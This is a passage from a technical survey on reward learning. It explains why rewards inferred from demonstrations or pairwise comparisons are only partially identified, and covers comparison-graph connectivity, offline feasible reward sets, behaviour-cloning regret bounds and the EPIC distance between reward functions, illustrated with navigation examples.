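The raw frequencies are zero, which would make both rewards minus infinity. A common fix is to add one imaginary observation of each action, but this makes the rewards equal and overrates the second action by 11.5. The observer can conclude that an unseen action is bad but not how bad, because the data give only an upper bound on its probability. With 95% confidence, an action missing from 10,000 visits has a probability below 0.0003, and so a log-probability below −8.1.

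The estimated policy is excellent by ordinary standards, since every probability is within about 0.0001 of the truth. But the inferred reward becomes unreliable when it is used where the expert's usual actions are unavailable. For example, a careful driver almost never crosses a solid line, and even more rarely drives onto a level crossing as the barrier falls. If an obstruction leaves only these two options, the log provides no basis for preferring to cross the line.

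In a state that the expert never visits, even the common actions have unknown probabilities. The observer can assume any policy and any value there, so the reward is unconstrained. An expert who always acts optimally leaves the reward unconstrained in more states, including those it could have reached but had no reason to. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that one restriction remains. If the reward in the unvisited region is very high, the reward for entering it must be low enough to explain why the expert stayed out.

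### What comparisons could identify

Many developers ask people to compare outcomes instead of demonstrating behaviour. The usual model, Bradley–Terry, gives each item y a score r(y). The probability that somebody prefers y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so a 73% probability corresponds to a score difference of about 1.0. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on score differences.

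For sequences of actions, the score is the return. Skalse and colleagues work out what would remain unknown if observers had unlimited data from several sources and knew how noisy the choices were:

| Unlimited data | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
| An entropy-regularised expert's policy in every state | Potential shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among the possible next states |
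| Trajectories of that expert | The same, plus all rewards on unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons between all possible fragments of trajectories | Only rewards on impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons between all complete trajectories from the start | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state, plus rewards on unreachable transitions |

Fragments determine the reward so well because they include single transitions and an empty fragment, whose return is 0. Comparing a transition with the empty fragment gives the transition's reward directly. However, a driver probably couldn't say reliably whether one minute on a certain road is better than nothing at all.

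The noise is useful here too, because people who always chose the better outcome would show only how they rank outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Suppose the choice is between a certain delay of 10 minutes and a coin toss between no delay and a long one. The long delay ranks last whether it is 15 minutes or 30, but the coin toss is the better choice only if it is 15.

All these results assume that people compare every pair of trajectories often enough to reveal the exact probability of each answer. A thousand trajectories form 499,500 pairs, and a real dataset contains a small fraction of them. As Rawat notes, the comparisons identify differences in reward only for the pairs they cover.

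### Two groups that nobody compared

The pairs that people did compare form a graph. In this one, five responses are the points, and each line joins two responses that annotators compared. The number on a line is the difference in score, with the better response on the left:

```
A ---1.0--- B ---0.5--- C          D ---2.0--- E
```

Nobody compared A with C, but the path through B gives a difference of 1.5, which predicts that 82% of people would prefer A. No path joins A to D. If C has a score of 0 and E has a score of c, the five scores are

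$$r(A)=1.5,\quad r(B)=0.5,\quad r(C)=0,\quad r(D)=2+c,\quad r(E)=c.$$

Every value of c fits the comparisons equally well, and more votes on the same three pairs would not change this. With c = −5, A is the best response and D and E are the two worst, but with c = 5, even E beats A.

The learning algorithm still produces a value for c. If each response has its own score, starting at 0, a gradient step on one comparison raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so each group's scores always sum to 0. A ends up at 0.83 and D at 1.0, so a policy trained on these scores picks D. D scores higher because its group happens to contain a large gap, not because of anyone's opinion of D.

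A few comparisons between the groups would fix c, but only roughly. With 16 evenly split votes between B and D, the standard error of c is about 0.5, however many votes the other pairs have. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure this weakness with a connectivity degree,

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{conn}}=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\text{mean of }[(f(y)-f(y'))-(g(y)-g(y'))]^2\text{ over compared pairs}}{\text{variance of }f-g\text{ over the test responses}},$$

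where f and g are candidate scoring functions. Their error bound is proportional to 1/λ_conn, which works like a coverage coefficient. In the example, two score functions that differ only in c agree on every compared pair, so λ_conn is 0 and there is no bound. A model with shared features can join the groups, but only if the features describe both groups correctly.

Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested them on general instruction-following. The model trained on SHP, the best-connected dataset, reached 78.4% accuracy. Two datasets focused on safety had larger gaps between scores but much lower connectivity, and their models reached 74.0% and 74.8%. Connectivity doesn't fully explain these results, because the less connected of the two safety datasets produced the slightly more accurate model. The most accurate model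 overall, at 82.2%, was trained on UltraFeedback, which also supplied the test questions.

Collecting clearer comparisons can make the comparison graph less connected. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies data that compare the best of N responses with another response. A larger N widens the gap between the two, but it also concentrates the comparisons on a few top responses, so middling responses are rarely compared with each other. If the other response is always the worst of its own group, the graph shrinks towards a single line between the best and worst responses.

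### When the constant is harmless

An unknown constant matters only if someone uses the reward to choose between the groups. Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own group and constant. If A, B and C answer one prompt while D and E answer another, c does not affect a model that only chooses a response to the prompt it has. The constant does matter if all five answer the same prompt, for example if A, B and C are attempts to help and D and E are refusals that annotators compared only with each other.

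The constant also matters if the current choice affects which group comes up next. In a long conversation, an assistant's reply influences the user's next prompt. An assistant trained on the total score could then raise that score by steering users towards prompts with a high constant, although no annotator judged one prompt better than another.

Adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy when tasks end. The route through Y has a return of −28 over two roads, and the direct route has −15 over one. Adding 30 to the reward of each road, but nothing after arrival, changes these returns to 29 and 15. The app now chooses the slower route because that route receives the bonus twice. In Cao and colleagues' setting, the process never ends and the constant applies at every step, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

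Connected comparisons can also identify the wrong quantity. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers people who compare states by long-term value while the learning algorithm assumes they are comparing immediate reward. The difference in learned reward between any two connected states then equals their difference in long-term value. For example, drivers may prefer being at a petrol station to being on an empty road because a full tank lets them go elsewhere. A policy trained on the resulting reward could keep returning to the petrol station.

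### Checking which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues argue that the effect of partial identification depends on how the reward will be used. The ambiguity doesn't matter for a given use if any two rewards that produce the same data also produce the same result. This is often true when the reward is used to find an optimal policy in the original environment. Unlimited trajectories from an optimal or entropy-regularised expert are sufficient for this, as are noisy comparisons between all trajectories. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach. It first describes the rewards that give the same comparisons, then examines which guarantees still hold.

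A strong argument against trying to recover the one true reward in every application is that some applications do not need it. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that understanding a person's preferences requires knowing their real motives, but merely imitating an expert does not.

Tolerance can disappear when the environment changes. The shaped reward of −1 instead of −10 for the road to Y did no harm while the road led to Y. Now roadworks divert it to junction Z, 10 minutes from the destination. The road's true return is −10 + 0.9 × (−10) = −19, so the direct route, at −15, is better. An app that still gives the road a reward of −1 computes its return as −1 − 9 = −10 and chooses the diverted road.

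When rewards depend on the next state, an expert's behaviour can also fit two rewards that differ on average once the transition probabilities change. One reward might subtract 10 minutes for taking a road whatever the traffic, while another subtracts 20 in a jam and nothing otherwise. If jams occur half the time, both average −10 and an expert behaves identically under either. If new traffic lights reduce jams to one trip in ten, the averages become −10 and −2. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, for any chosen value, some reward that fits the expert's original policy has that value as its new average. Comparisons between individual trips could separate the two road rewards, because people would see which trips had jams. Combining data sources therefore helps when one can distinguish rewards that another cannot.

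### Planning for the worst reward that fits

The tolerance test gives only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that it is often hard to carry out and treats a negligible difference between rewards as a failure. Their alternative measures the possible damage. For a feasible set 𝓡 and a loss L(r, x) from decision x when the true reward is r, they choose

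$$x^{*}\in\arg\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal R}L(r,x).$$

The remaining worst-case loss is the "uninformativeness" of the data for that use. A developer can use it to decide whether to act or to collect more feedback.

Their experiment estimates how strongly a simulated person, Alice, prefers one driving policy to another. Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road, and the algorithm receives six pieces of feedback, consisting of one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The true difference in return is 0.39. Across the feasible set, which contains every reward that fits the feedback, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust estimate is the midpoint, 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82, whereas picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could give an error of up to 1.64. The interval contains 0, so the feedback does not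 establish which policy Alice prefers, but an ordinary reward-learning algorithm would have returned a single number with no sign of this.

In the comparison graph, the robust approach must also assume limits on the scores. Without them, c can be anything and every choice has an unlimited worst-case loss. If scores must lie between 0 and 4, choosing A can lose up to 2.5 compared with D, and choosing D can lose up to 2 compared with A. The robust choice between them is therefore D, but only because D's group contains a larger gap, which raises D's lowest possible score. The calculation is correct, but the result depends on the assumed limits, and nobody has judged D against A.

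The finite-data algorithm covers a narrower problem than the general formula. Lazzati and Metelli prove that it can estimate the difference between two policies from demonstrations and comparisons with a polynomial number of samples. But for each demonstration, it must explore the expert's environment freely to find out what else the expert could have done. Estimating a feasible set from fixed data, without exploration, is a separate problem (see "Inferring a reward from a fixed set of demonstrations").

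Both responses also assume that the true reward is in the feasible set, which requires a correct model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate consider it unrealistic to expect any such model to be completely right. A wrong temperature alone can cause a large error. If a driver's temperature is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer will infer that every difference in reward between actions with the same next state is half its true size. The worst case over the resulting set can then be less severe than the outcome under the true reward.

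## Inferring a reward from a fixed set of demonstrations

Many rewards fit even unlimited demonstrations (potential shaping alone gives infinitely many), so theorists now often treat inverse reinforcement learning as estimating the feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards that fit. Much of this work assumes the learner can explore the environment and ask the expert what to do in any state. A developer who has only a fixed set of demonstrations, such as last year's trip logs from one experienced driver, can do neither.

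### Two definitions of a feasible reward

Most of the results below concern tasks with a fixed number of steps H, no discounting and a deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in a given state. Write π_E for the expert's policy and Q^E for its value function. The older definition calls a reward feasible if

$$Q^{E}(s,\pi_E(s))\;\ge\;Q^{E}(s,a)\quad\text{for all }s,a.$$

The expert must therefore act optimally in every state, including states that no trip ever reaches. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, restate a classical formula for such rewards:

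$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-A(s,a)\,\mathbf 1[a\neq\pi_E(s)].$$

V can be any function of the state that is 0 after the last step, and A can be any nonnegative function. The V terms are a form of shaping, and A is the penalty for departing from the expert's action. To use the formula, a learner must know the expert's action in every state and the transition probabilities of every action. Both are "for all" conditions, which signal a coverage assumption.

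Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, propose a weaker definition. It asks only that the expert earn the highest possible return from the starting states:

$$J_r(\pi_E)=\max_{\pi}J_r(\pi).$$

If the driver's routes never pass through the old harbour, it no longer matters which way the driver would turn there. Every reward that meets the older definition also meets this one, and both definitions include the same rewards if the expert visits every state.

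With the new definition, we no longer need to know what the expert does in unvisited states. But the maximum is still taken over all policies, including those that use roads missing from the logs, and the returns of those policies depend on where the roads lead.

### A road that nobody took

Suppose the driver always takes the road to junction Y and then the motorway. A farm track also leaves from the start, but it doesn't appear in any log. Depending on the day's roadworks, the track leads to Y or to another junction, Z. Each junction has one road onward. Let q be the unknown probability that the track leads to Z.

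A candidate reward represents how much the driver dislikes each road, in equivalent minutes. In all four candidates below, the road to Y has a reward of −10 and the motorway −20, so the driver's return is −30. A candidate is feasible if the track's return is no higher than −30.

| Candidate | Reward for the track | Reward for the road from Z | Track's return if it leads to Y | Track's return if it leads to Z | Verdict |
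|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15 | −18 | −35 | −33 | Feasible |
| 2 | −5 | −20 | −25 | −25 | Infeasible |
| 3 | −5 | −40 | −25 | −45 | Undecidable |
| 4 | −15 | −5 | −35 | −20 | Undecidable |

Candidate 3 is feasible if the track always leads to Z and infeasible if it always leads to Y. The logs look the same in both cases, even with infinitely many trips, so any algorithm gives the same answer in both, which is wrong in one of them. Therefore, no algorithm can learn the feasible set under the new definition. The older definition has the same problem, and if Z had two roads onward, the learner would also have to know which one the driver prefers.

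Lazzati and colleagues respond by changing what the learner estimates. Let P be the true transition probabilities, and let P′ stand for any alternative that agrees with P on every state-action pair the data cover. Each P′ is a world that the data cannot rule out, and each has its own feasible set 𝓡_{P′}. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that are feasible in all of these worlds, and the super-feasible set contains those that are feasible in at least one:

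$$\mathcal R^{\cap}=\bigcap_{P'}\mathcal R_{P'}\;\subseteq\;\mathcal R_{P}\;\subseteq\;\bigcup_{P'}\mathcal R_{P'}=\mathcal R^{\cup}.$$

The true feasible set lies between the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets because P is one of the worlds. With full coverage, P is the only one, so the three sets coincide. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, without full coverage, the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets are the tightest inner and outer limits anyone can learn from the data. In the example, only candidate 1 is in the sub-feasible set, and only candidate 2 is outside the super-feasible set.

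The sub-feasible set includes the reward that is 0 everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Membership in the set therefore guarantees only that a reward is consistent with the expert's behaviour. A developer who trains a system on a "surely feasible" reward still has to check what other behaviour that reward makes optimal.

### Estimating the two sets

The algorithms of Lazzati and colleagues use two datasets. One comes from the expert. The other comes from a behavioural policy, which may try other actions but must sometimes take the expert's action in every state the expert visits. The simpler algorithm, IRLO, works as follows:

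1. From the expert's data, list the states visited and the action taken in each.
2. From the behavioural data, list the state-action pairs that occur and estimate their transition probabilities from frequencies.
3. Treat these estimates as exact, and allow any transition probabilities for pairs that do not occur.
4. For a candidate reward, compute the highest and lowest returns that these worlds allow, and use them to test whether the reward belongs to each set.

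PIRLO, the second algorithm, adds a form of pessimism by allowing any transition probabilities within a margin of error around the estimates. This shrinks the estimated sub-feasible set and enlarges the super-feasible set, so with high probability the true feasible set lies between the two even when data are limited.

Suppose test drivers take the farm track 20 times and reach Z on 8 of those trips. Candidate 3 is feasible whenever q is at least 0.25, so IRLO, which uses the estimate of 0.4, accepts it. But the 95% margin from Hoeffding's inequality is 0.30, so q could be as low as 0.10, and a method that allows for this margin classifies the candidate as undecidable. With 80 arrivals at Z in 200 trips, the estimate is still 0.4 but the margin falls to 0.10, so the same method classifies the candidate as feasible.

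Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO's three verdicts to check rewards produced by other methods, and tried this on recorded highway driving. A developer who gets the verdict "undecidable" knows that the missing information is about an action the expert did not take, so more demonstrations by the same expert would not supply it.

For IRLO, the number of behavioural trajectories needed is at most about

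$$\frac{H^3 Z\,\ln(1/\delta)\,\bigl(S_{\max}+\ln(1/\delta)\bigr)}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\rho_{\min}},$$

up to logarithms and a fixed multiplier. Here Z counts the combinations of state, action and step that the behavioural policy can reach, S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at one step, and ε is the permitted distance between the estimated and true sets. The smallest probability of any of these combinations, among those with a probability above zero, is ρ_min.

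The second term is the number of trajectories needed to see every such case once. A 95% chance of seeing a given case takes about 3,000 trajectories if the case has a probability of one in a thousand, and about 3 million if it has a probability of one in a million. The required size of the expert's dataset includes only a term of this kind, whatever the accuracy ε, because the first visit to a state shows which action a deterministic expert takes there.

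PIRLO's stronger guarantee adds a term proportional to H⁶/(ρ_E ε²), where ρ_E is the smallest probability with which the behavioural policy visits a state-action pair on the expert's path. With H = 10 steps, ρ_E = 0.001 and ε = 1 on a scale that runs to 20, H⁶/(ρ_E ε²) is a billion.

The definition of ρ_min includes only values above zero, so the bound does not reflect missing coverage. If one test driver in a million takes the farm track, the bound runs into the millions. If nobody takes it, the track drops out of the bound, which may then look excellent. The missing coverage instead widens the gap between the sub-feasible and super-feasible sets. The theorem guarantees accurate estimates of both sets but does not limit how far apart they are.

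### When the expert is the only source of data

Many developers have no behavioural data, only the expert's. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the expert is deterministic, every reward in the sub-feasible set then satisfies

$$r(s,\pi_E(s))\;\ge\;r(s,a)$$

for every action a in every state s that the expert visits.

The proof uses a visited state s and an action a that the expert never takes there. The data contain no information about where a leads, so they are consistent with a world in which it leads to the same next states as the expert's action, with the same probabilities. In that world, a policy that copies the expert except for taking a in state s differs only in its immediate reward there. If r(s, a) were higher than r(s, π_E(s)), this policy would earn more than the expert, so the expert would not be optimal in that world and r would not be feasible in every world.

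Candidates 2 and 3 both fail this condition, since they give the track −5 and the road −10. Excluding candidate 3 rules out a sensible explanation, because a driver may avoid a pleasant track that leads to a very bad junction. Inverse reinforcement learning is supposed to uncover motives like this, where someone accepts a worse first step for a better outcome. The condition is also not sufficient. Candidate 4 satisfies it but is still undecidable, because the track might lead to an excellent road.

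Under any surely feasible reward, then, an agent can imitate the expert in every state the expert visited by considering only the immediate reward. A reward of 0 for the expert's action and −1 for any other is always surely feasible, yet it only restates the demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning in this setting is close to copying the expert and has the same limitations.

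The restriction disappears if the learner has some knowledge of the alternatives. Suppose test drives show that the farm track always leads to Z. Candidate 3 then gives the track a return of −45, so the candidate becomes surely feasible even though it gives the track a higher immediate reward than the road. More generally, if the learner knows the transition probabilities of an alternative action and they differ from those of the expert's action, some surely feasible reward gives the alternative a higher immediate reward. The extra data do not have to come from an expert, but someone has to take the action, which is difficult to arrange when the action is dangerous.

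### What copying guarantees

Behaviour cloning copies an expert by supervised learning. The learner fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state, without estimating a reward. Its weakness is that the policy is trained on states the expert visited but later has to act in states reached through its own actions.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this leads to compounding errors and a regret bound that grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a copy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step on the expert's path. Over H steps, the probability of at least one mistake is at most Hε. After a mistake, the copy may be in states with no data and lose up to 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most H²ε.

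With an error rate of 0.1% per step and no recovery after the first mistake, the expected loss is 4.9 over 100 steps and 368 over 1,000 steps. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the expected losses would be 0.1 and 1.

Off the expert's path, the density ratio is infinite. The bound is still finite because it uses the worst-case outcome there and limits only the probability of leaving the path. The bounds in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) are therefore proportional to R, the range of the total reward. If one mistake can cause a crash, R has to include the reward lost in the crash.

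They also show that the square is often avoidable. Their version of cloning minimises the logarithmic loss, as standard language-model training does, by choosing the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. For a deterministic expert and n recorded trajectories, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

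where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The number of steps does not appear, except through R. With rewards of up to 1 at each of 100 steps, R is 100. For 10,000 trajectories, about 12 million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.6. The classical bound multiplies by another factor of H, which gives about 20 if its fixed multiplier is 1.

The proof uses whole trajectories instead of single steps. Regret is at most R times D, where D is the probability that the copy would disagree with the expert at least once during a trajectory. D is the same whether the expert or the copy chooses the actions, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. The shift from the expert's states to the copy's states therefore does not increase this bound.

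Longer trips also do not make D harder to control. A deterministic policy that disagrees with the expert on 10% of trips has a 0.003% chance of matching the expert on all 100 recorded trips, whether a trip has ten steps or a thousand.

The result requires that the candidate policies include the expert's and that the number of candidates not grow quickly with H. The second condition usually means using one set of parameters for all steps, as neural networks do. If each step has its own separate policy, ln|Π| grows in proportion to H, and the dependence on the square of H returns for any method that learns from fixed data. If the expert acts randomly, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and when every step can earn a reward, the number of trajectories needed can again grow with the square of H.

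Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game *Beam Rider*. The copy's regret did not grow with the number of steps when the total reward was scaled to the same range. They caution that the theory may not account for practical problems such as a candidate set that omits the expert's policy.

This guarantee is better than the feasible set's for someone who only wants to match the expert's performance in the same environment. It holds for any reward within the range R, without identifying which one is correct. Some uses do need an inferred reward, such as planning for a changed road network. They depend on the values the reward assigns to actions the driver did not take, which are the values the expert's data constrain least.

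### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Zhao and colleagues keep the older definition, with the expert optimal in every state, and make the estimated reward pessimistic. For each choice of V and A in their formula, they estimate the corresponding reward r from the data and subtract a penalty that is large where data are scarce. With high probability, the result r̂ is nowhere above r. If r̂ also gives the expert nearly the same return as r, with an error of at most ε, then a policy π̂ that is optimal for r̂ satisfies

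$$J_r(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;J_{\hat r}(\pi_E)\;\ge\;J_r(\pi_E)-\varepsilon.$$

The first step holds because the penalty only lowers rewards, and the second because π̂ is optimal for r̂. The data only have to cover the path of the expert, or of another policy used for the comparison. If the expert supplied all the data, the method needs about H³S ln N/ε² trajectories for S states. Here ln N measures the variety of functions V and is at most of order S. A lower bound shows that the dependence on coverage and accuracy is unavoidable.

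This method gives up on recovering the expert's motives exactly. Under r̂ the expert may be only nearly optimal, and Lazzati and colleagues object that even this holds only when the behavioural policy is close enough to the expert's. The penalty for an action with no data is a multiple of H, so it can outweigh all the reward the action might earn. A planner will avoid the farm track whether the underlying reward is candidate 1 or candidate 3. This is a sound policy, but we can't infer from it why the driver avoids the track.

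### Measuring how badly a reward fits

A feasible set treats all rewards outside it as equally wrong. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace this yes-or-no test with a score, the return that the expert loses under a candidate reward:

$$\mathrm{loss}(r)=\max_\pi J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi_E).$$

In the paper's example, an expert who could have had a cake or soup eats a muffin. One reward gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1, while another gives the muffin 0 and the cake 1. Neither reward is feasible, because both rate the cake above the muffin. But the expert loses only 0.01 under the first reward and 1 under the second, so the first describes the expert much better.

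Scoring each reward by how much the expert loses under it, rather than only deciding whether it is feasible, can reduce the amount of data needed. Suppose there are many states, each with two actions, and every reward gives θ for the first action and 0 for the second, with the same θ in every state. An expert who always takes the first action is consistent with any θ from 0 to 1. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, the only feasible θ is 0. To learn the feasible set, an algorithm therefore has to check the expert's action in every state, even though one number describes the whole reward. The expert's loss is much less sensitive to a single exception, which changes it by at most a millionth when there are a million equally likely states.

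With a fixed dataset, the loss still depends on where untried actions lead. The method therefore reports its lowest and highest values over all the worlds that fit the data. For the farm track, these are:

| Candidate | Driver's lowest loss | Driver's highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 |

A highest loss of 0 means that the reward is surely feasible. If the developer instead accepts any reward with a highest loss of at most 5 minutes, candidate 3 passes, so the method can represent a motive that the negative result excluded. But candidate 2 also passes, even though it is infeasible in every world. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that a higher threshold allows a wider range of explanations but also larger errors.

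Like any limit on average regret, the threshold also allows large losses in rare situations. If the driver reaches a state on 1% of trips, a reward could favour an untried action there by 500 minutes and add only 5 minutes to the average loss. The developer would need a separate limit for a safety-critical state.

The offline algorithm no longer requires the behavioural data to cover the expert's path. But its bound on the number of behavioural trajectories still contains the inverse of the smallest positive visitation probability, and the algorithm applies only to problems small enough to represent in a table. The paper's algorithm for linear features scales to large state spaces, but it has to explore the environment.

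### Covering only the expert's path

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, prove a guarantee that needs transition data only on the state-action pairs the expert visits. Their method estimates a model of the environment, then looks for the reward whose best policy in that model gives the expert's recorded actions the highest likelihood. That policy receives a bonus for randomness and a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.

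The likelihood is hard to optimise directly, so the algorithm uses a substitute. The gap between the two is at most a constant times

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^{E}}\bigl[\lVert P(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1\bigr],$$

which is the model's average error under the expert's occupancy d^E. With enough data on the expert's pairs, the reward that the substitute selects has a likelihood within ε of the best achievable. In experiments on simulated robots, the method outperformed earlier ones by a large margin, especially with few demonstrations.

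The guarantee is about likelihood, not distance from the true reward. Both the likelihood and its substitute use policies planned in P̂, so an error in P̂ about the farm track affects both equally and does not appear in the gap between them. If P̂ wrongly shows the track leading to Z, candidate 3 may explain the driver's choices very well in the model, though not in the real road network. The uncertainty penalty makes the track less attractive in planning but does not correct the error.

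Zeng and colleagues also model the expert with a policy that gives every action a positive probability. A real expert who behaved this way would eventually take the farm track and every other reachable road, so covering the expert's path would amount to full coverage.

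## Checking a reward by its distance from the true one

Developers can usually compare a learned reward directly with the true one only in benchmarks, where somebody has written the true reward down. For other cases, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) suggests measuring the distance to a substitute reward learned from a much larger set of human data. It also suggests comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting a large group that agrees, although methods trained on the same data may all be wrong about the same missing cases.

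### Why subtracting the rewards misleads

The simplest distance between two rewards is the L₂ distance, which squares their difference on every transition, adds up the squares and takes the root. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that this distance can be huge between rewards that rank all policies identically, and tiny between rewards that rank them in opposite orders. If the navigation app counts seconds instead of minutes, every reward changes by a factor of 60 but the routes stay the same. Potential shaping also changes the rewards without changing the best policy. If a programmer divides all the rewards by a million and gets the sign wrong, the result is very close to the scaled-down reward with the right sign, but its best policy is the worst one under the true reward.

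Developers can instead train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. This takes a lot of compute, and if the policy does badly, they can't easily tell whether the reward or the training failed. A good result can also mislead them. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The trained agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite.

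### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to compare two rewards without training a policy. It begins by removing potential shaping. The user chooses a distribution over states and another over actions, and replaces each reward R with a "canonical" version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr].$$

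Here S and S′ are independent draws from the distribution over states, and A is a draw from the distribution over actions. Shaping lowers the average reward for leaving s by Φ(s), apart from a constant, so subtracting that average adds Φ(s) back. The average reward for leaving s′ cancels γΦ(s′) in the same way, and the last term cancels the constants.

For example, take a reward that consists only of shaping, so that its canonical version should be 0. Let Φ be 10 at junction Y and 0 at nine other junctions, with γ = 0.9 and equal weights. The road from X to Y then has a reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Drives from Y to a random junction average 0.9 × 1 − 10 = −9.1, drives from X to a random junction average 0.9, and drives between two random junctions average −0.1. The canonical reward for the road from X to Y is

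$$9+0.9\times(-9.1)-0.9-0.9\times(-0.1)=0.$$

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. A coverage distribution 𝒟, also chosen by the user, sets how much each transition counts. The distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation with another reward, so switching from minutes to seconds doesn't change the distance.

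### The regret bound and its constant K

Let R be the true reward and D its EPIC distance from the learned one. Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the learned reward has a regret of at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,D}{1-\gamma},$$

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is a coverage coefficient. For each transition and time step, K times the transition's weight in 𝒟 must be at least the probability that the policy makes this transition at that step. This has to hold for the best policy under the true reward and for the best policy under the learned one. K can be larger than a coefficient based on occupancy, which averages over time steps.

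Covering two policies is much easier than covering all of them, but one of the two is the best policy for the learned reward. That policy tends to visit transitions where the learned reward is wrongly high. Finding out which transitions it visits would require training it, which EPIC is meant to avoid. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend a coverage distribution that is broad over plausible transitions.

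With finitely many states, uniform weights guarantee that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 10 states and 4 actions, there are 400 combinations of state, action and next state, so each has a weight of 1/400. A policy might make one of these transitions with certainty at some step, so K can be 400. With ‖R‖₂ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is

$$\frac{16\times400\times1\times D}{0.1}=64{,}000\,D.$$

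To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the distance must be below about 0.000016, which requires a correlation above 0.9999999995. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can have a regret above 20, so the bound guarantees nothing at a distance of 0.0003. In one of the paper's experiments, the distance between the true reward and itself came out as 0.00004 to 0.00006 rather than 0, because it was estimated from samples.

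Excluding impossible transitions reduces K. If every action has only one possible next state, 40 transitions remain and K is at most 40, which allows a distance of 0.00016. However, Skalse and colleagues note that some of EPIC's theoretical results fail if the user removes shaping with one distribution and computes the correlation with another. For continuous spaces, Gleave and colleagues replace K with a distance between distributions and assume that rewards change smoothly, so nearby data can make up for a missing transition.

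### A wrong reward at distance zero

Two rewards can have a distance of 0 and still lead to very different behaviour if the coverage distribution misses a single transition. Suppose the true reward for a trip is minus the number of minutes it takes. The main road reaches the destination's front gate in 15 minutes, and a lane reaches the back gate in 60. The learned reward is correct except that it gives the lane −5 instead of −60. Nobody has driven to the back gate, so the user's distributions give no weight to it or to the lane. The distance is therefore 0, but a driver who maximises the learned reward takes the lane.

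Neither step of EPIC then uses the lane's reward. The canonical rewards are identical on every transition with nonzero weight, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. A policy trained on the learned reward takes the lane and wastes 45 minutes. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply here because no finite K satisfies its condition when a policy takes a transition of weight 0. A developer who looks only at the distance would conclude that the learned reward is perfect.

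Gleave and colleagues built a reward of this kind, called Mirage, for a task where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured distances from the true reward with data from a policy that acts at random, from an expert and from a mixture of the two:

| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixture | Return of trained policy |
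|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

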